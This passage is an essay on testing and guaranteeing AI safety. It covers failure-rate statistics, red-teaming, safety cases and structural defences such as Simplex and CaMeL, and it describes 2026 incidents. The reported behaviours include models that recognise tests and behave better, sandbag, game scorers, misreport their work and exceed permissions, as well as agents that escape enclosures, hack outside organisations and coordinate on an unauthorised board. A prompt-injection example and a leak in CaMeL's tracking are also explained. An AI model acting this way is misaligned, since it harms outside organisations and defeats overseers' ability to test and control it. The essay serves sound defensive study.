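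Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

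Fixing each failure and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

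Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with a different kind of statistics. Suppose a tester has no opinion about a program beforehand and then runs it for t₀ hours without a failure. They calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without one as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the tester would first have to observe a billion such hours. Someone who believed from the start that the program was extremely reliable could be confident sooner, but nearly all of that confidence would come from the prior belief rather than the test.

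A developer might base such a belief on its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced n products, all of which met their target. For someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but AI companies release new models largely because the new models can do things the old ones couldn't. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining a good record with a long test without failures helps only modestly.

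They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence has to build up again afterwards. This is a serious problem for neural networks because retraining a model to remove one failure changes weights that affect many other behaviours, so the old test results may no longer apply.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester who records only whether each answer was acceptable cannot tell whether a question the model handled safely had a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance of producing a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, and use it to predict future failures.

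They can often measure it without waiting for a failure. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying these along a particular dangerous answer gives the chance that the model will write exactly that answer. The researchers then look only at the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If p is the probability for the worst of n queries, their method assumes that, for large n,

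−log(−log p) = A + B · log n

where A and B are numbers that they estimate from those ten queries. In an invented example, suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so a tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by a third:

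| Number of queries | Chance of the dangerous answer from the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But among a million users, someone would probably find a query that produces a dangerous answer once in every 15 attempts. Small risks also add up across many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

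Jones and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Of all their forecasts of the worst query, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

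Those two figures imply that the forecasts outside the factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The absolute errors averaged under two percentage points, so the large ratios mostly concern tiny probabilities. The method also gave false reassurance less often than the simpler one, underestimating the risk 34% of the time compared with 72%.

The same approach worked for undesirable choices by the model itself. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power or prevent its shutdown. For the most harmful set of instructions, the forecast probability of choosing the bad option was off by five percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it has tools and a long task.

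The method extends a test set's reach by only a limited amount. Jones and colleagues forecast behavior over at most three orders of magnitude more queries than they tested, while companies' models answer billions of queries a day. The researchers also drew the test queries and the simulated real ones from the same source, but in practice attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it.

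### Searching for failures, and planting them

Another way to get more from a limited number of tests is to search for failures deliberately, which AI companies call *red-teaming*. A person or program tries many ways of making the model misbehave and refines those that come close. This usually finds failures much faster than random sampling, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use and miss common ones. Littlewood and Strigini similarly describe stress tests of ordinary software as more useful for finding bugs than for measuring reliability.

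If a search for flaws finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the skill of the searchers. One way to test their skill is to plant a flaw and see whether they find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to please the automated systems that score answers during training. The model had learned about invented quirks of these systems, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and exploited them. Four teams that knew only that something was wrong had three days to find out what. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

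Anthropic then gave the job to AI agents. A single agent identified the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

These success rates help to interpret a clean audit. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. An audit that would find such a flaw 42% of the time, and never raises false alarms, finds nothing. The chance of a flaw falls only to about 6%:

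(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) = 0.06

An audit that would find the flaw 95% of the time would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 0.6%. Developers should therefore publish how often their auditors find planted flaws, along with what those auditors found in the model to be released. Even then, the calculation assumes that a natural flaw is about as hard to find as a planted one. Nobody knows whether it is, since researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of.

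### Releasing in stages

Developers can also treat limited use as a test. A company that lets its staff use a model before releasing it to the public can see how the model behaves on real tasks instead of simulated ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, partly because it kept looking for ways around obstacles that had stopped earlier models.

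OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of evaluating each action separately. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, by late July, had seen no serious breach in several weeks.

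The replay is weaker evidence than the several weeks of use. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to those failures, so they should have done well. The replay also covered only a small number of situations. OpenAI most needs to know how the safeguards handle a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI has applied the same idea to training. In August, the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

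The size of each step determines how much harm a staged release can do. After n uses without a failure, the true failure rate may still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many uses, it could produce up to 30 failures, however large n was. If it has twice as many, it could produce up to six. Staged release is therefore a good method when a company can tolerate that many failures and learn from them, but not when even one would be a catastrophe. The first stage must also be contained. OpenAI's wasn't in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

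### When a model recognises the test

All these methods rely on the model behaving in tests much as it does in use. Littlewood and Strigini also made this a condition for ordinary software, noting that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A language model might also change its behaviour because someone is testing it, which ordinary software doesn't normally do.

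In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also edited the reasoning in some cases. The model took fewer covert actions when its reasoning described the situation as a test, and more when they removed such remarks. This is good evidence that recognising a test can itself improve a model's behaviour.

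In the same study, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult a set of rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model mention evaluations more often, so part of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests.

How much this matters depends on how many tests a model recognises. Suppose it behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises, and misbehaves in the others as often as it would in use. Its true rate of misbehaviour is then 1.26 times the measured rate if it recognises 20.6% of the tests, which hardly affects a decision, but 100 times the measured rate if it recognises 99%. We can't tell from the model's written remarks which percentage is closer to the truth, because it may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

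Researchers can sometimes look inside the network instead. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When its researchers suppressed patterns of activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The increase gives a rough idea of how much the original tests understated the model's misbehaviour, provided the researchers found the right patterns.

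GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when instructed to, so a poor score is no longer strong evidence that it can't do a task. This doesn't establish that it underperforms on its own.

One remedy is to base tests on real use, since a test that resembles ordinary work gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI recommends that tests match the tasks people actually give a model, including their length, and says its tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. But records of ordinary use don't contain the situations that matter most, such as a real opportunity to seize control of critical infrastructure.

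### When the test is too easy

A test of what a model *can* do must also include tasks the model fails. Otherwise the result is only a lower limit on its ability. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

Long tasks are expensive to create and check, so test sets tend to contain few of them, and a few results support only weak conclusions. If a model fails all five of the longest tasks in a set, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can try ten times would almost certainly succeed at least once. If the model completes all five, its failure rate could also be as high as 45%, and testers would learn nothing about its performance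 on tasks ten times as long.

This limits how well a company can justify releasing a model by claiming that it lacks some dangerous ability. The claim is convincing if the model fails easy tests of that ability. It becomes much less convincing as models get closer to passing the hardest tests anyone has managed to write, which is also when the claim matters most.

### The model that failed

Testing has nevertheless changed what companies do. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It also more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services that might be unsafe.

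Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything regarding safety and alignment has a "trade-off". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, while the *Journal* says OpenAI scrapped the release. Both are partly right, since OpenAI gave up this version but hopes to train later models from the same base. In November, OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

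The tests succeeded here because they compared two models, which is far easier than showing that one model almost never fails. If the old model misreported its actions in 5% of tasks and the new one in 10%, about 430 tests of each would usually reveal the difference. (These rates are invented; Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the *Journal* did not identify the two evaluations.) No feasible test would detect a rise from one failure in a billion to two, even though it doubles the risk.

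The case also shows only that OpenAI will hold back a model that is obviously defective as a product. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work annoys customers, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold the model back. A better test of the company's standards would be a model that customers love but that fails an evaluation for some rare, catastrophic behaviour.

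### What a safety case adds

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a more demanding way to use test results. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

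The idea of applying safety cases to AI is older. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In the same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four arguments that such an explanation could use:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Safeguards would stop it if it tried.
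- It could cause one but won't.
- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

A claim that a system can't cause harm requires tests hard enough to reveal what it can do, while a claim that it won't misbehave requires tests it doesn't recognise as tests. A test result that is useless for one argument may therefore still support another.

OpenAI's guidelines mostly concern whether a model is aligned and whether safeguards would stop it, not whether it could cause a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz's summary, developers would review the tasks and grading used in training, measure alignment, track whether models recognise or game their tests, and describe containment and monitoring. Before a training run, staff would write down how it might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run, and the company would need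 a way to pause it or return to an earlier version of the model.

A safety case can support a much stronger conclusion than any one of its tests. Suppose the claim is that a training run will almost never harm an outside system, and tests support three statements:

1. The model tries to leave its closed environment in at most one task in 1,000.
2. At most one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.
3. The monitor misses at most one successful attempt in ten.

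Multiplying these figures gives at most one undetected escape in ten million tasks. By the rule of three, about 6,000 trials without a failure would support the three statements, while testing the conclusion directly would take 30 million.

The saving depends on each figure still holding after the earlier failures have happened, and the tests may not support this. A model may be best at finding gaps and avoiding notice in the same tasks where it tries hardest to get out. In the worst case, one unusual situation leads to all three failures, and the rate could then be as high as one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with backup programs written by separate teams. An input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

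A safety case therefore adds an argument about how the evidence fits together, and that argument needs its own evidence. For the training run, testers could check whether the monitor misses more of the successful escape attempts than of the failed ones. Without a written argument, they might not think to run that test. Although the document doesn't make a system safer, this is the best reason to require safety cases.

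Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. They therefore treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

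AI companies have a similar incentive to start from the conclusion, since a finished safety case allows an expensive training run to go ahead. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a large improvement, but he doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when it is blocked, which would give the company many more events to learn from than successful escapes alone.

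AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, goes further and says that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe, so full and correct safety cases are not yet possible. Even how to word the main claim is an open problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as concerning deployment in a given context. A training run is harder to cover because it is meant to change the system. The model tested halfway through will be different by the end, so the developer has to repeat the tests as the run continues and decide beforehand which results would stop it.

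## Safety built into the structure of a system

A safety case for an AI agent usually depends on estimates of how the model behaves, such as how often it tries to leave a closed environment. A *structural guarantee* doesn't need these estimates because it limits harm through the way people build or enclose the system, whatever the learned part does. For example, a spring can shut a gas valve when the power fails. As long as the spring works, people can know that a power cut won't leave the valve open without understanding the controller.

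### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the best-known version of this idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article in *IEEE Software*. A later paper, "Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns" (Sha, 2008), explains it with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, and also have a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, whether the fast sorter is a program or a person.

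This works because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. A controller's commands are harder to judge, since there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha's *Simplex architecture* only has to check whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover after a command from the complex controller. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system allows the command without checking that it is correct.

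Suppose the gas valve fills a tank whose pressure must never exceed 8 bar, and a neural network decides how far to open it. The engineers know that:

- the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second when the valve is fully open, and not at all when it is shut;
- the sensor is wrong by at most 0.1 bar;
- the system reads the sensor every 0.2 seconds;
- the valve takes at most one second to shut.

A simple controller takes over from the network and shuts the valve whenever the reading reaches 7.3 bar. When the reading is just below 7.3 bar, the true pressure could be almost 7.4 bar. It could rise by 0.1 bar before the next reading and by another 0.5 bar while the valve closes, which brings it to 8 bar at most. The tank will stay within its limit whatever the network outputs.

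The drawback is that the network can't use the range between 7.3 and 8 bar. The engineers can recover some of this range by having the system check each command as well as the pressure. If the valve is a tenth open, the flow is a tenth of the maximum, and the network's command is to leave the valve there, the pressure can rise by only 0.06 bar before the valve is shut. The system can therefore allow that command at readings up to 7.84 bar.

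Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated software for normal flight control and a secondary controller that uses simpler control laws developed for the 747. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Boeing trusted the older control laws because they had been in use for more than 25 years. A secondary controller can therefore be valuable without a proof, but the strength of the guarantee then depends on the controller's record.

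Simplex requires engineers to know which states the system can recover from and to have a simple action that recovers it. Tanks and aircraft usually meet both conditions. For a software agent, doing nothing is often a safe fallback, but nobody can recall an email it has already sent to a stranger. The system has to judge such an action before it happens, and a sensible rule for emails is much harder to write than a pressure limit.

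### Keeping instructions apart from data

Agents that read email or web pages are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to find Bob's address in some messages and send him the time of a meeting. One of the messages, from an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to someone else. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but that protection depends on the model's behaviour. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), which analyses eleven real attacks on agents, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it.

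CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains clearly how it works. A *privileged* model sees the engineer's request but not the messages. It writes a short program to read the messages, extract Bob's address and send him the time. A *quarantined* model then reads the messages and extracts the address. Only this model sees the attacker's instruction, and it can't send anything because it has no tools.

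The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending mail to any address that came from an untrusted message. That would also block the honest request here, because Bob's real address came from a message too. The engineer would have to confirm the address or write a looser policy.

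Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for agents. It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Other researchers have measured larger losses. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that in tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, CaMeL cut task completion from 64% to 30% and the share of successful attacks from 31% to zero. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers propose rival defences, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup, so a well-tuned version might do better.

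Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before the data had been read. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to carry out whatever repairs a report recommends, the model must write the plan without knowing which repairs to include.

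The same team also ran 949 attacks on each model in a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. CaMeL is still not redundant for GPT-5.5, because under the rule of three, 949 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and that bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. CaMeL's protection is supposed to extend to attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *The Same Zero* (2026) notes in its subtitle that identical attack rates can imply different guarantees.

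The few attacks that still succeeded exposed a weakness in how the agents pass text to one another. In one of the team's examples, a first agent asks a second to fetch information about job applicants from a database, then asks a third to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protects all three agents and treats the database's contents as untrusted. But the first agent includes the summary in its request to the third, which treats the whole request as trusted instructions. An attacker's text in the summary can then make the third agent send the applicants' details to an outside address.

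Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness affects any hierarchy of such agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which stopped all the attacks in their tests but lowered success in the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. A guarantee for one agent therefore doesn't automatically carry over to a team, much as the safe valve and the safe pump could together produce an unsafe pressure.

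Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case because what they should click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a similar design kept up to 57% of the performance of larger models. It stopped attackers from adding steps to the plan, but they could still use a malicious screen to steer the agent into a step the plan had included for a different situation.

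### A predictor without goals

Simplex and CaMeL are designed for the possibility that a learned component will attempt something harmful. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a learned component that doesn't try to act at all. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

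The proposed "Scientist AI" would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and an inference system would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train both to be accurate, not to bring about particular outcomes or please users. Much of the data is text written by people who have goals and sometimes lie, so the system would treat a report that "the valve is safe" as evidence that someone wrote those words, which may have several explanations.

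Such a system could help scientists choose experiments, or it could guard an ordinary agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action will cause harm. Suppose the agent proposes opening a valve, and the guard has two theories about the gas network. Under the first, which has a probability of 99%, opening the valve has a 0.01% chance of causing an explosion. Under the second, the chance is 50%. The average risk, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 0.51%, so a guard with a threshold of 0.1% would block the action, whereas it would have allowed it if it had used only the more likely theory.

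This averaging also gives a limit on the true risk. If the correct theory has probability w, its contribution to the average is w times the true chance of harm, so

true chance of harm ≤ estimated chance ÷ w

So if w is at least 1%, an estimate of 0.05% guarantees that the true risk is at most 5%. Bengio and colleagues developed limits of this general kind in an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). But w is zero if the correct theory isn't among those the system considers, and then the estimate guarantees nothing. A realistic system would also have far too many theories to average exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate the average, and someone would have to know how large its errors could be.

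I think the proposal is only partly structural. Engineers can see from the design whether a predictor has tools or keeps a memory between questions, but not whether training has produced a system without goals. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, which would be an advantage over training methods that get more dangerous as they get more effective. However, their 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no experiments testing this.

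Even a perfect predictor could be part of a dangerous system. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and have a simple program carry out the answers. Its predictions could also change what happens. If it predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training it on the accuracy of such predictions could favour answers that influence the outcome over well-founded ones, so developers would have to score it only on events its answers could not have affected.

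### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The seller of a neural network could have planted a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that the buyer can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

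For example, suppose a company buys a model that converts a sensor's voltage into a rate of gas flow. The true relationship is a straight line: three times the voltage, plus two. The model is right almost everywhere, but the seller has made it output 0 at 5 volts, where the correct value is 17. To find the rate at 5 volts, the company runs the model on two random voltages instead, say 1 and 3. The model outputs 5 and 11, and the line through those points reaches 17 at 5 volts. The company repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs elsewhere don't change the result.

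The points must be random. If the company asked about voltages close to 5, the seller could have falsified all of those answers too without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. But the seller can't falsify the answers at most random points without the company noticing that the model is bad.

The guarantee for this method depends on several conditions:

- The model is accurate on average. The buyer can check this with random examples.
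- The correct answers are close to a simple function of a known type. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear functions, polynomials, and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, which include shallow decision trees.
- The inputs follow a suitable distribution that the attacker doesn't control. For the basic linear method, they must be spread uniformly over a bounded region without holes or dents.

The basic method also magnifies errors. For a linear function with n inputs, a final error of at most δ requires the original model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 100 inputs, the model must be 2,000 times as accurate as the answer the buyer needs. But the method needs no more questions as n grows, whereas training a replacement would take more examples. A later method in the same paper reduces the growth in error, provided that the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

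None of this works for a language model today, because nobody knows a simple function that approximates the right answer to every prompt. The method also doesn't help against a fault that makes the model wrong on average. But it does show that a buyer who knows enough about the task may still be able to get a guarantee when a fault can't be detected.

### Has the problem only moved?

A sceptic could reply that all these designs still need verification, though not of the model. People have to verify the structure, its specification and the assumptions about its surroundings, and a mistake in any of them can remove the guarantee.

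Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs on time and works correctly under all the faults the engineers assume. In the tank example, the network must not be able to overwrite the 7.3 bar threshold. If the network could keep the processor busy for two extra seconds, the pressure could rise by another bar, to 9.

CaMeL has had faults of this kind. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that its tracking of secrets can miss information that a program reveals by *not* doing something. Suppose a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich, and changes the note if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the note stays unchanged and CaMeL never marks it as secret, although it now reveals something about the balance. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, and the step that reruns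 them is outside its tracking. An attacker who can see whether a policy blocked each attempt learns one yes-or-no answer per attempt. Twenty answers are enough to work out the exact dollar amount of a balance up to a million dollars.

*The Same Zero* describes a mistake in a specification. A gate was supposed to check where an agent sent things by looking at fields with names such as "recipient" and "email", but AgentDojo's email tool calls its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". Even if the gate's code were proven to check every field on its list, an attacker could still use the fields that weren't on it.

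Faults can also occur outside the system. If a fault upstream makes the tank's pressure rise by 1 bar a second instead of 0.5, the pressure could reach 8.6 bar even though every component meets its specification.

The best reply is that the structure can be far smaller than the model. The rule that decides when to shut the valve compares one number with another, and the check on a sorted list takes a few lines of code. Engineers have verified far larger programs, such as the operating system core seL4, while nobody can verify a model with billions of weights. The structure also doesn't have to become more complicated when a developer switches to a more capable model. If Yao is right that the work of checking a system grows with its expressiveness, building safety into the structure is a way to keep the part that needs checking small.

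Garby and colleagues put this into practice by designing a small programming language for agents. They proved, and the proof checker Lean verified, that untrusted or secret information cannot influence a program's results except where the program explicitly allows it. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that an AI model writes while the agent is running, but it leaves out what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. The proof applies directly to the software that calls the model, so the running system is less likely to differ from what was proved.

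On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. With the checks on, CaMeL completed half as many. Two of 1,296 attacks on the new agent succeeded, presumably through information flows that its policy allowed.

Nikolaou and colleagues also make use of the small size of CaMeL's plans. Before the agent uses any tool, their software turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and checks that each path obeys the rules. For example, a security team might require that no agent disconnect a computer without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the software reports it and the model writes a new plan. The method treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it doesn't need to check each number of repetitions separately, but it will reject some safe plans. This is verification in the strict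 sense, but it covers only the few lines of code in the plan, not the model that wrote them.

So the reply mostly succeeds for the structure. It is less convincing for the specification and the surroundings, because a short program doesn't make it easier to list every field that can carry an address or predict every fault in a gas network. The same difficulty applies to the world models of guaranteed safe AI. Still, a narrow rule such as "no file leaves this machine" is easy to state and would rule out a good deal of harm.

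Keeping the agent useful is the harder constraint to meet. An agent on a machine with no connections needs no rules about email because it can't send email. Each connection that makes the agent more useful requires another rule, and each rule could contain a mistake.

### What failed in 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested enclosures that AI companies relied on. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. KTVU reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, so the agents could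 do harm without planning to.

The agents were assumed to be isolated from the outside world and from each other, and both assumptions failed. The second failure is easy to overlook, but it greatly increases the risk. If each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be an 11% chance that at least one did. Isolation between agents would probably limit the escape to one agent, but a shared board makes that agent's discovery available to all 1,200.

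Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. It found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, KTVU reports. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and some dated back to April. The people running them wrongly assumed that the test environment matched its design. In a hacking test, the model is supposed to attack something, so only the boundary of the test environment protects outsiders.

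The cases were also rare, with one organisation involved for every 47,000 runs. If they had been spread evenly, someone checking 5,000 runs would have had a 90% chance of finding none. But a misconfiguration affects particular groups of runs, so checking each group's setup would probably find the problem much faster than reading random transcripts.

Meta had a similar failure in August. It said that a misconfiguration in tests by Irregular, a security company, had given Meta's model access to the internet. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, so public reports may well undercount such failures.

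On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The company had assumed that its filter blocked every route to outside services, but at least one was still open.

These enclosures were built without a proof, so their failure doesn't show that verified ones would fail, but it does help show what a proof would have to cover. Verified isolation already exists for some software. Researchers have extended the proofs about seL4 to show that a correctly configured system stops programs from passing information to each other except through permitted channels. The proofs assume that the hardware works as specified, and they don't cover what one program can deduce from another's timing.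 Within those limits, this kind of guarantee would have helped against the shared board in July, if OpenAI could have run its agents on such a system.

But "correctly configured" is the condition that failed at Anthropic and Meta. A proof about an enclosure's code doesn't help if someone connects the enclosure to the wrong network. Companies would also need to check automatically, before each run, that the actual connections match the permitted ones, and block any run that fails. This check requires no new mathematics and would be worthwhile even for unverified enclosures.

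The September incident is more like the case of the gate that checked the wrong fields. Proving that the filter blocked everything on its list would not have blocked a route that the list left out. A better specification would block all traffic except a few named connections, so that a forgotten route stays closed. Each permitted connection would need its own check, because an agent might reach a forbidden service through an approved one.

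Even a verified enclosure with no network connection has to release some output to be useful. If engineers take code that an agent wrote in the enclosure and install it in a power station, the enclosure no longer limits what that code can do. They would have to verify the code separately or put it behind a controller like the one on the tank.

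## Choosing and combining the options

A power station that runs an agent's code behind a simple controller combines all three of Yao's options. The controller limits harm whatever the code does. Engineers kept the controller simple enough to verify, which applies Yao's first option to one part of the system. The company accepts the remaining risk, such as a fault that makes the pressure rise faster than anyone assumed.

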